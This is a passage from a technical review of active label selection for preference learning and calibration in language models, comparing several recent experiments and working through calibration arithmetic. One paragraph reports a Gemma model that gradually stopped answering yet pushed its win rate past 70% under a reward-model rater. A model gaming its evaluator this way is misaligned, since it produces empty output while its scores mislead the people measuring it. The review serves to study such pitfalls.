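| Periodic | A model retrained every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | The current model, updated every 64 labels | Two of 16 responses, at random |
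| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated every 64 labels | The pair of the 16 with the highest variance |

The tenfold figure compares offline training with information-directed exploration, so it includes the benefit of constant updating. The effect of targeting uncertainty is the difference between the online method and information-directed exploration. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves and conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains, but they don't say how many labels selection alone saves. According to their review, active selection in earlier work reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

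The comparison between these two methods is otherwise fairly well controlled. Information-directed exploration uses a larger reward head, but a larger head didn't help the other methods. The random version was also a strong baseline. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then got sharply worse, but Asghari and colleagues prevented this in both the random and uncertainty-based versions by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

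They also project a thousandfold gain, with one million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a billion offline labels lies 5,000 times beyond the data. To get there, they fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with a curve that has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

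If both methods follow such curves, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ labels under the new method grows as a power of $n$. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million imply a power of about 2.2. If the power were 1.8, with the same gain at 20,000 labels, the gain at one million would be about 230-fold. The projection therefore depends heavily on the fitted slopes, and on both curves keeping their shape far beyond the measured range.

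### No consistent gain for twenty times the computing

In April 2026, Oh, Lee and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using about 10,000 prompts each for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Reward models or OpenAI's GPT-5 models supplied the labels, and most results are averages of three runs.

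The language models learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It treats the change from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$ as an implied reward, with $\beta$ setting the scale:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

On harmlessness, active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations of rater and model. On instruction following, random selection had the higher rate in six of nine. With GPT-5 as the rater, the 7-billion-parameter model won 54.7% of comparisons with its starting version after training with random selection, and 49.0% after training with active selection. Random selection also did better when two smaller GPT-5 models were the raters.

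Win rates can be misleading. In one run with the reward model Beaver as the rater, a small Gemma model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet its win rate had passed 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven general benchmarks.

Active selection appeared to do better than random selection only on this second measure. When the Gemma model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with Beaver as the rater and by 12.4 with a weaker reward model, DeBERTa. With active selection, it hardly changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise fragile models. With DeBERTa as the rater, a Llama model similarly lost 11.5 points with random pairs but 0.9 with active selection.

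However, these averages depend on very few bad runs. The standard deviation behind the 9.6-point drop was 15.9 points, about what we would expect if one run of three had collapsed and the others hadn't changed. The pattern for the Llama model reversed on instruction following with DeBERTa, where active selection lost 9.4 points on average and random selection gained 1.1.

The experiment also only partly tests targeting uncertainty. Its rule first picks the prompts to which the model gives the least predictable replies, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. This second stage picks the comparisons the model is most certain about, since a difference of 3 means that it gives one response a 95% probability of winning. The first stage adds up unpredictability over all the tokens in a reply, so it favours prompts with long replies and counts harmless variation in wording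 as uncertainty.

Researchers describe this kind of rule inconsistently. Oh and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues. *CoAct* (2026) uses rules from the same paper as baselines but describes the choice of pairs in the opposite way, as picking those with the lowest certainty. Results for "active preference learning" may therefore concern opposite rules.

Oh and colleagues found no consistent saving in labels from active selection, which is a stronger objection to it than the extra computing time. Active selection took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, about 20 times as long as the nine seconds for random selection. Gleave and Irving assume that each comparison takes a person five minutes, so the extra three minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they avoided even one comparison.

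### Clear winners or close calls?

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many more rules under the same conditions. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote a response, an ensemble of small reward heads estimated each response's quality and uncertainty, and a rule picked two responses for a language model to judge. The main prompt collection provided about 60,000 comparisons. The researchers trained a fresh 8-billion-parameter language model by DPO and, separately, a fresh reward model on each rule's comparisons.

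The table shows how much each rule raised the average score on four language-model benchmarks and the score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. All scores run from 0 to 1. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as meaningful if it is at least 0.008 on the benchmark average or 0.02 on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Pair it chooses | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
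| InfoMax | The most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst, after judging all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A 32-billion-parameter model's response and a 0.6-billion one's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, the rule that most directly targets uncertainty, did worse than random selection for the language model and about the same as random selection for the reward model. Double Thompson sampling, which performed best in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, did worse than random selection for both models. DeltaUCB beat random selection for both by choosing pairs in which one response might be much better than the other.

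With DeltaUCB or a related rule that adds randomness, the language model did better on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons than on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match training on the complete dataset.

Most of DeltaUCB's advantage seems to come from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, with uncertainty adding little. DeltaQwen uses no labels or uncertainty estimates and treats the larger model's response as the better one, yet it produced the best language model in the table. MaxMin selects the same kind of pair as DeltaUCB, but uses the judge's actual scores instead of uncertain predictions. DeltaUCB beat MaxMin by 0.009 and 0.021, barely more than the thresholds for a meaningful difference. However, DeltaUCB needed far fewer judgements, because MaxMin requires scores for all 30 responses.

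The gains were also uneven. More than half of DeltaUCB's total improvement across the four language-model benchmarks came from AlpacaEval 2, which is meant to reflect human preferences. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, DeltaUCB gained 0.025 and random selection gained 0.028. Given enough data, random selection also did much better when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with either of two other training methods.

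These results seem to contradict Zhao and Jun, who argue that comparisons between closely matched responses are the most informative. They report that their selection rules consistently beat earlier methods, both in the accuracy of the reward model and in picking the best of several responses. But their goal is a reward model that picks the better response in every comparison, so labels on pairs with an obvious winner are wasted.

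DPO trains a language model to write more like the winning response, so it uses the same label differently from a reward model. If raters prefer A to B by 55% to 45%, then 45% of labels will push the language model towards the less popular response. If the difference in reward is 3, only about 5% will. Labels on pairs with a clear winner are therefore less noisy for DPO, even when a reward model learns little from them because it already predicted the winner.

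This explains the language-model results better than it explains why DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model. The comparisons in RewardBench 2 differ from those in the training pool, so resolving the pool's close comparisons may not help much there. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

### Significance tests on small reward models

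*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares active with random selection using five ways of estimating uncertainty. Its reward models are small networks that score the movements of simulated robots, so the results may not carry over to language models. The experiment is still useful because it varies the uncertainty estimate while keeping the selection rule fixed.

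In each of 12 tasks, the networks started with eight labels and then received labels for 60 more comparisons from a pool of 150,000. Software generated the labels from the robots' true rewards, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. The active versions selected comparisons by mutual information, the measure of disagreement that BALD uses. Zhou and Biyik recorded the log-likelihood of 3,000 test labels after each new label, and summarised each run by the normalised area under the resulting curve. A method scores well if it learns quickly and ends up with good predictions.

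| How the network estimates uncertainty | Active minus random | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of last-layer weights | +0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection significantly beat random selection for three of the five methods, although the Laplace result would narrowly miss the usual threshold after correcting for five tests. Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, gained too little from active selection to establish a difference. PreferenceEKF updates an estimate of the network's weights and their uncertainty after each label. It works with 200 combinations of weights to save computation.

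PreferenceEKF gained little from active selection, partly because it already did well with random labels. Its active version scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble but only 0.01 higher than its own random version. PreferenceEKF with random labels therefore beat the ensemble with actively chosen ones by about 0.04. In this experiment, the reward model's learning method affected the score more than the choice of comparisons did.

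### Why the results conflict

The table compares the experiments on the differences that could explain their conflicting results. The last column shows the result for the rule closest to pure uncertainty targeting, even where another rule did better.

| Experiment | Pairs available | Labels | Closest rule to pure uncertainty, against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | 16 existing pairs at a time | 4,096 from people | No significant difference |
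| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 new responses from one model | Up to about 40,000, simulated | Better, especially early |
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 new responses from the current model | Up to 200,000, simulated | Better, by an unstated amount |
| Oh and colleagues | New responses from the current model | About 10,000, simulated | No consistent difference, with a mixed rule |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 responses from different models | About 60,000, simulated | Worse for the language model, similar for the reward model |
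| Zhou and Biyik | 150,000 existing pairs | 60, synthetic | Better with three of five estimates |

Gleave and Irving's suggestion about existing pairs is plausible, since a selection rule can't pick an informative comparison that isn't in the pool. Dwaracherla and colleagues had 100 new responses per prompt, which gave them 4,950 possible pairs. But Melikidze and colleagues had 435 pairs per prompt, from 30 very different models, and selecting purely by uncertainty still did no better than random selection. Zhou and Biyik's ensembles did gain from active selection within a fixed pool. New responses may help, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for active selection to improve results.

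Active selection can fail when the uncertainty estimate is poor. Zhou and Biyik used the same selection rule with an ensemble and with dropout, and it helped only the ensemble. Gleave and Irving's low correlations suggest a similar problem. Their ensemble members were copies of one model, each with its own final layer and sample of the data. Nothing in training kept the copies different from one another, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues trained their heads to stay different.

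Estimation quality can't explain all of the results, though. Melikidze and colleagues used the same general design of small heads on a frozen model, and both InfoMax and double Thompson sampling produced worse language models than random selection. DeltaUCB succeeded with the same kind of estimates because it selected a different kind of pair.

Noisy labels are a weaker explanation. Gleave and Irving think they impaired uncertainty sampling in their experiment because the noise varied greatly between comparisons. But double Thompson sampling reduced the number of labels needed by 90% in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, where the simulated rater was also noisy. When given the same pair twice, that rater gave the same label only about 62% of the time, the rate expected if it chose one response in every pair about 75% of the time.

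However, that noise came from a simulated rater, which drew its labels from the same preference formula that the reward models assumed. Real people may depart from that formula. When Zhou and Biyik replaced their synthetic labels with ones from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted preferences well. They attribute this to differences between the workers' preferences, which their method can't represent because it was designed for a single annotator.

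The strength of the random baseline explains more of the conflict. The largest reported saving comes from comparing uncertainty-based selection with constant updating to random selection without constant updating. Random pairs from an old model are a weak baseline because the language model soon stops writing such responses. Random pairs from the current model are a stronger one because they already concern the choices it now has to make. Oh and colleagues used this stronger baseline and found no consistent gain over it, which they attribute to the variety already in the model's own responses.

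The baseline isn't the whole explanation either, because Asghari and colleagues found that using uncertainty gave a further gain over the same kind of baseline. They trained a reward model on every new label and used it to train the language model, while Oh and colleagues used DPO with a rule that mostly selected for clear winners. Asghari and colleagues had also tried updating the language model without a reward model, but the results weren't competitive. A reward model can apply what it learns from one informative comparison to many other responses. DPO trains the language model directly on the pair, so it depends more on the pair containing a response worth imitating.

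The choice of rule therefore has to fit what the labels are for. Double Thompson sampling worked when the reward model was used to pick the best of 100 responses, but failed when its comparisons were used to train a fresh model by DPO. According to Melikidze and colleagues, it often compared two strong answers, which left little difference to learn from. Someone planning to collect human labels would do well to first test a few rules against random selection on a small batch, using the same model and training method as in the final run.

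### Which experiments measured calibration

Most of these experiments evaluated label selection by win rates, accuracy or benchmark scores, none of which measures calibration. Gleave and Irving plotted calibration and found that it improved with larger models and more training data. But they didn't compare calibration between models trained on selected labels and models trained on random ones.

Dwaracherla and colleagues reported the log penalty on predicted preferences, which depends on both calibration and discrimination. They used it to compare a single reward model with an ensemble, not to compare selection rules. Only Zhou and Biyik measured expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score after both active and random selection. They tested one simulated walking task, with three runs per method.

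## Does labelling the uncertain cases improve calibration?

It is not yet known whether labelling the uncertain cases improves calibration in the language models that people use as assistants. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would compare the calibration of a model fine-tuned on labels for uncertain cases with that of a model fine-tuned on the same number of labels for randomly chosen cases.

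Some experiments come close to testing this. Margatina, Barrault and Aletras (2021), in *On the Importance of Effectively Adapting Pretrained Language Models for Active Learning*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model used to classify text, and measured its expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier score. But their calibration results compare ways of training BERT, not ways of choosing which examples to label. On their smallest dataset, allowing up to 20 passes through the labelled examples instead of three greatly improved both accuracy and calibration. Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *Which Examples to Annotate for In-Context Learning?*, used larger language models but put the labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

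Two other experiments use image classification. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) compares calibration after labelling uncertain images with calibration after labelling randomly chosen ones. *Optimizing Active Learning in Vision-Language Models via Parameter-Efficient Uncertainty Calibration* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Machireddy and Krishnan, 2025) fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

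| Experiment | Model | Use of the labels | Calibration comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margatina and colleagues | BERT | Fine-tuning | Between training recipes |
| Mavromatis and colleagues | Language models that write text | Examples in the prompt | Hard with easy examples |
| Bui and colleagues | Image classifiers | Training | Uncertain with random cases |
| Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues | CLIP, as an image classifier | Fine-tuning | With and without a calibration penalty |
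| Zhou and Biyik | Small reward models for simulated robots | Training | Actively chosen with random cases |

### How hard cases can distort a correction

Uncertain cases are mostly hard ones, so a correction that fits them may not fit the rest. Suppose a model answers 800 easy questions with 95% confidence and gets 95% of them right. It answers 200 hard questions with 70% confidence and gets 40% right. The model is miscalibrated only on the hard questions, where its confidence is 30 points too high. These are 20% of the total, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

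If people label only the hard questions, they will find the model 30 points overconfident. Lowering its confidence by 30 points on every question would correct the hard ones, but the model would then have 65% confidence and 95% accuracy on the easy ones, and ECE would rise to 0.24. Lowering confidence only for answers at 70% would bring ECE to zero.

| Correction | Gap on easy questions | Gap on hard questions | ECE | Brier score |
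|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.104 |
| All confidence lowered by 30 points | 0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.158 |
| All confidence lowered by 6 points | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.096 | 0.100 |
| Only the 70% answers lowered by 30 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.086 |

Labelling randomly chosen questions would suggest the 6-point correction, because average confidence over all 1,000 questions is 90% and accuracy is 84%. This correction raises ECE far less than the 30-point one, but ECE is still worse than with no correction. Shifting every confidence score by the same amount is the wrong kind of correction for this model, whichever questions people label.

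More flexible corrections can fit both groups, but only with labels from both. Platt scaling fits two parameters, and labels at 70% confidence fix only one point on its curve, so they don't determine the correction for answers now at 95%. Temperature scaling may also fail if the labelled examples contain too many of one class, according to *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023).

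Flexible corrections also need more labels. In Khan and Misri's tests, Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling only from about 40 labels per group.

Targeting can help if the correction adjusts each confidence level separately. Of 100 random labels in the example, only about 20 would be on hard questions, so the estimate of accuracy on those questions would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Putting all 100 labels on hard questions would reduce the standard error to 5 points. But the easy questions would then have no labels, and the 95% confidence on them is right only because the example assumes it.

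The best division lies in between. If $w_g$ is the share of questions in group $g$ and $a_g$ is the accuracy there, sampling noise worsens the expected Brier score least when the number of labels in each group follows

$$n_g\propto\sqrt{w_g\,a_g(1-a_g)}$$

In the example, this gives 47 labels on easy questions and 53 on hard ones. Hard questions get far more than their 20% share, but almost half the labels still go to questions that an uncertainty-based rule would skip.

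### Reweighting the selected labels

A pollster who has interviewed too many people from one town can give each of their answers less weight. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out weights of this kind for active learning. Suppose people label $M$ cases from a pool of $N$, and the selection rule picked the $m$-th case with probability $q_m$ from those still unlabelled. The weight on that label is

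$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Under random selection, $q_m$ is $1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. A case gets a weight below 1 if the rule was more likely than random selection to pick it, and above 1 if the rule was less likely to.

Suppose people label 100 of the 1,000 questions, and the rule is ten times as likely to pick a given hard question as a given easy one. The first label has a weight of 0.35 if the question is hard and 2.62 if it is easy. About 68 of the 100 labels will be on hard questions, so the model's accuracy on the labelled questions will be about 58%. With the weights, the expected estimate is 84%, which is the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

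The weights make the selected labels represent the whole pool, as random labels would, but they can't make the wrong kind of correction work. A single shift fitted with these weights would still be about 6 points and would still raise ECE to about 0.096.

The method also requires every case to have some chance of selection. A rule that always picks the most uncertain case breaks this condition, and weighting can't correct for easy questions that nobody labelled. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth suggest occasionally picking a case at random. If the rule does this 10% of the time and otherwise picks a hard question, about eight of the 100 labels will be on easy questions. Those few labels, each with a weight between nine and ten, then determine the estimate for all 800 easy questions.

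Weighting the labels during training helped linear regression, but Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth found that it made neural networks for classifying images slightly worse or no better. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. The selected cases are unusually hard, which makes the average penalty look too high, while a flexible network partly memorises its training cases, which makes the penalty look too low. Weighting removes only the first bias, so nothing offsets the second.

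Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on networks that memorise less. If the explanation were complete, the weights should have helped these networks. The weights removed the selection bias, but the log penalty on test data didn't change. Murray and colleagues suggest that the weights also add noise, which offsets the benefit. Neither study used language models, but fine-tuned language models can also memorise their training examples, so there is little reason to expect a better result from them.

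The weights are more useful for measuring a finished model, since nothing is being fitted to the labels. They give an unbiased estimate of any average over cases, such as the Brier score. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so it is not such an average, but the weights can still correct the accuracy measured within each bin.

Targeting hard cases is close to ideal for this purpose. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth prove that if each case's chance of selection were exactly proportional to its penalty, the weighted estimate would equal the whole pool's average with any number of labels. Nobody knows the penalties in advance, but in the example the average Brier penalty is 0.33 on hard questions and 0.05 on easy ones, so favouring hard questions brings the selection chances closer to that proportion.

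### Hard examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Mavromatis and colleagues asked which examples are worth labelling for this purpose. Their method, AdaICL, works as follows:

1. The model predicts a label for every unlabelled example, and the less confident half count as hard.
2. Software links each hard example to others with similar meanings.
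3. It picks the example whose links cover the most hard examples, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on.
4. People label the chosen examples, and the model predicts again with these labels available, until the budget runs out.

The experiments usually allowed 20 labels, and each prompt contained the five labelled examples most similar to the new question. Step 3 keeps the method from using its labels on near-duplicates or outliers.

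To test calibration, Mavromatis and colleagues built a second version that picked easy examples surrounded by hard ones. They report reliability plots for two tasks, news topics and film reviews, each at one point in the labelling process. In these plots, choosing hard examples reduced ECE from between 0.20 and 0.30 to about 0.1. With easy examples, the model tended to be overconfident.

This is encouraging, but easy examples are a weak comparison. Half of the pool counts as hard by definition, so a random selection would be about half hard, and its ECE might well be closer to AdaICL's. The gap also depended on the labelling round, since ECE changed abruptly from one round to another.

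The selection problem is also likely to be smaller here than in fine-tuning. Software chooses examples similar to each new question, so an easy question may get different examples from a hard one, whereas a fine-tuned model uses the same changed parameters for every question.

### Choosing cases by their estimated calibration error

A prediction can have low confidence and still be well calibrated, so Bui and colleagues select the cases where the calibration error seems largest.

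The CUSAL method estimates the calibration error for an unlabelled case from labelled cases with similar predicted probabilities. If the model is 90% confident in a prediction, and 70% of its labelled predictions near that confidence were correct, the estimated error is 20 points. CUSAL picks the cases with the largest estimated errors and breaks ties by choosing the case with lower confidence. Unlike a rule that picks the most uncertain cases, it can pick confident predictions, including some of the repeated errors that measuring disagreement between answers would miss.

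Bui and colleagues compared CUSAL with other rules on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The figures are averages of ten runs. The last column adds ECE to accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the classifier was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Images | Selection rule | ECE a quarter of the way | Final ECE | Final accuracy | Implied confidence |
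|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 0.121 | 0.058 | 93.2% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | Least confidence | 0.123 | 0.033 | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| MNIST | CUSAL | 0.089 | 0.030 | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| SVHN | Random | 0.139 | 0.103 | 87.6% | 97.9% |
| SVHN | Least confidence | 0.134 | 0.087 | 89.5% | 98.2% |
| SVHN | CUSAL | 0.123 | 0.081 | 90.1% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 0.238 | 0.200 | 77.9% | 97.9% |
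| Fashion-MNIST | Least confidence | 0.248 | 0.188 | 79.6% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CUSAL | 0.225 | 0.165 | 81.9% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.338 | 0.287 | 63.8% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Least confidence | 0.345 | 0.278 | 66.1% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CUSAL | 0.329 | 0.261 | 67.0% | 93.1% |

This is the clearest published support for the idea that targeted labels improve calibration more than random ones. Selecting the least confident predictions was about as good as random selection early on but ended with a lower ECE on all four image datasets, and CUSAL did better still.

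But the classifiers don't seem to have become more cautious. Their average confidence (last column) hardly changed from one rule to another, and ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to it. On CIFAR-10, confidence was even slightly higher with targeted labels. So targeted labels may have improved calibration mostly by helping the classifiers learn more about the images, because the classifiers had started out overconfident.

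The differences between rules are also small compared with the error that remains. On CIFAR-10, the best rule left an ECE of 0.261, whereas rescaling with 100 random labels per model removed most of the ECE of Hayes and colleagues' error predictor. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that cheaper training on the consistency of a model's own answers, followed by training on 1,000 graded answers, did almost as well as using about 560,000 graded answers. If so few labels are enough, selecting them more carefully would save little labelling.

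Bui and colleagues tested targeting combined with rescaling. They set aside a fifth of the labels on low-confidence cases to fit a temperature, and got lower accuracy and a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than with CUSAL. They attribute this to the loss of training data. However, a temperature fitted only to low-confidence cases may not have suited ordinary ones, so fitting it to a random sample would have been a fairer test of rescaling.

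They also prove a bound on the calibration error of unlabelled cases. The proof assumes that the error estimates are unbiased and that the trained model is well calibrated on the selected cases. The bound can extend to the other cases only if the selected ones still have the largest errors after training. Lowering all confidence by 30 points, as in the earlier example, would break this condition, because the hard questions would then have no error and the easy ones would have a large error.

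### Calibrating the model before it selects

Better calibration might also improve selection, since accurate confidence should make it easier to identify the cases a model is likely to get wrong. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues trained CLIP with a penalty for low entropy on wrong predictions and high entropy on right ones, then selected the images with the highest entropy for labelling. Over eight rounds on four image datasets, ECE was lower than with entropy-based selection alone.

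Both versions used entropy to select cases for labelling, so the difference in ECE shows the effect of the added penalty but doesn't show whether labelling uncertain cases worked better than labelling random ones. The penalty resembles the training objective Krishnan and colleagues used on language models, which also improved some uncertainty scores without targeting uncertain cases.

Results from materials science give reason to doubt that calibrating a model before choosing what to label always helps. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of chemical compounds, leaving out every compound that contained a particular element. They adjusted the models' uncertainty to match their errors on familiar compounds, then used the adjusted uncertainty to select unfamiliar compounds for labelling. This method generally needed as many labels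 to reach the same improvement as selecting at random or by the original uncertainty.

The adjustment sometimes made uncertainty estimates for the unfamiliar compounds less accurate. One model trained on data without fluorine had an average error in predicting formation energy about 30 times as large on fluorine compounds as on familiar ones. An adjustment based on the familiar errors could not account for that increase. Labelling only hard questions causes the reverse problem for the same reason, which is that the correction is fitted to one kind of case and applied to another.

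### What the labels teach about unfamiliar questions

The labels discussed so far are mostly used to measure or correct confidence. In fine-tuning, their content also matters, because the model learns to produce similar outputs. If people write correct answers to questions the model can't answer, training on them may teach it to answer confidently even when it doesn't know the answer.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B on trivia. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies on the same questions with different labels:

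| Labels on familiar questions | Labels on unfamiliar questions | Behaviour on new unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Right answer | More and more wrong answers |
| Right answer | "I don't know" | More and more "I don't know" |
| A mix of right answers and "I don't know" | The same mix | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

The training data for the last two copies contained "I don't know" equally often, but only the copy trained to give that answer on unfamiliar questions learned to decline selectively. This is the best evidence from a fine-tuned language model that the choice of cases to label matters, although it concerns when the model declines, not the accuracy of a stated probability. Kang and colleagues used an answer key to identify unfamiliar questions, so their method would catch the repeated errors that selection by disagreement misses.

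They explain the pattern as a blind guess that the model learns during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't easily teach a model facts it has no background knowledge for, but the model can reduce its training loss by learning which kind of response usually goes with unfamiliar questions. In a multiple-choice experiment, the right answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, and the model's guesses on new unfamiliar questions shifted towards B and C.

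The same happened with models trained to judge whether an answer was right. They learned to rate answers to unfamiliar questions as right when all such answers in training were right, and as wrong when all were wrong. Under the Brier penalty, a model that can't tell which unfamiliar answers are right does best by predicting the share that were right in training.

Targeted grades might improve calibration by teaching a model how often it is right on hard questions. If it is right on 40% of them, grades on a representative sample should teach it to give such questions about 40% confidence. Its confidence on easy questions could stay at 95%, as long as it can tell the two kinds apart and training includes enough easy ones. The sample must be representative because keeping only interesting failures would teach the model a default confidence that is too low. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

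### Removing unfamiliar claims or flagging them

Long answers mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when human-written training answers contain claims the model is unsure about.

Wu, Ni and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each claim. Suppose a model continues "Paris has a population of" with the figure in the training answer 50% of the time, a conflicting figure 30% of the time and something unrelated 20% of the time. Excluding the unrelated continuations, the training answer's figure has a share of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The claim's uncertainty is one minus the product of such shares over all its tokens. They counted the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar.

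Their first method, UNITcut, has another language model rewrite each training answer without its unfamiliar claims. The table shows results for models trained on the full set of answers from LFRQA, a collection of detailed human-written answers in seven fields. In the tests, the models wrote biographies and described things that have no Wikipedia page. A language model scored how informative their answers were compared with a baseline model's, with 50 meaning equally informative.

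| Model | Training answers | True claims, biographies | True claims, descriptions | Informativeness, biographies | Informativeness, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 50.2% | 73.8% | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UNITcut | 70.5% | 88.9% | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Original | 49.6% | 80.6% | 47.5 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | UNITcut | 54.4% | 83.1% | 39.7 | 45.2 |

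Removing unfamiliar claims raised the share of true claims in all 32 comparisons in the study, which also varied the amount and mix of training data. Informativeness fell in every comparison for Llama and in 5 of 16 for Qwen. Part of the gain in truthfulness may come from models making fewer and safer claims.

According to Wu, Ni and colleagues, earlier work by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning rarely increased hallucination if it stopped within about five passes through the data. Wu, Ni and colleagues trained their own models for only three passes, but training on unfamiliar claims still did harm. Experts who write answers to the questions a model is most uncertain about will produce mostly claims that are unfamiliar to it, so the risk is greatest when people target uncertainty.

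The second method, UNITref, keeps the original answers and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. After training, the models write such lists themselves. Wu, Ni and colleagues scored the lists by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of uncertain claims that a model flags and the share of other claims that it does not flag. Random flagging scores 50%. The models scored 57% to 72%, and their answers were about as truthful and informative as before.

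They were much worse at flagging false claims, with a balanced accuracy of only 50% to 55%. Even flagging claims directly by the uncertainty score, with the best possible threshold, would have reached only 57% to 66%. The training labels recorded the model's uncertainty, so the model could not learn from them which of its confident claims were false. Grades from people who check the claims would provide that information, but only if they checked some of the confident claims too.

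### What it costs to decline

A model can also learn to decline whole questions. R-Tuning, introduced by Hanning Zhang and colleagues, grades a model's answers and uses refusals to express low confidence. Such training can reduce errors, but a model that declines too often withholds correct answers.

In the earlier example of 800 easy and 200 hard questions, a model that declines all the hard ones avoids 120 wrong answers and gives up 80 right ones. If it instead declines 200 questions at random, like the copy of Llama 2 whose "I don't know" labels were unrelated to familiarity, it avoids only 32 wrong answers and gives up 168 right ones.

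Whether a model should decline hard questions depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When it scored zero, the model increasingly declined. When declining scores zero, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 60%, so the model should decline hard questions that it gets right 40% of the time. If a wrong answer lost only 1 point, the threshold would be 33%, and the model should answer all of those questions.

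## Can people supply reliable labels for the cases a model finds uncertain?

People can often label the cases a model is unsure about, but they make more mistakes on them than on others. A vague question or thin evidence makes a case hard for both people and models.

At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had five or six crowd workers judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. An AI model with a search engine judged the same sentences up to 50 times each, and its confidence was the share of its verdicts that matched the most common one. The study treated labels from more careful raters as correct.

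| Sentences | Number | AI model right | Majority of workers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence of 62% or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

Workers were more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences it was unsure about, so using their verdicts on those and the model's on the rest gave 89.3% accuracy (last row), better than either alone. But the workers were 11 percentage points less accurate on the uncertain sentences than on the others.

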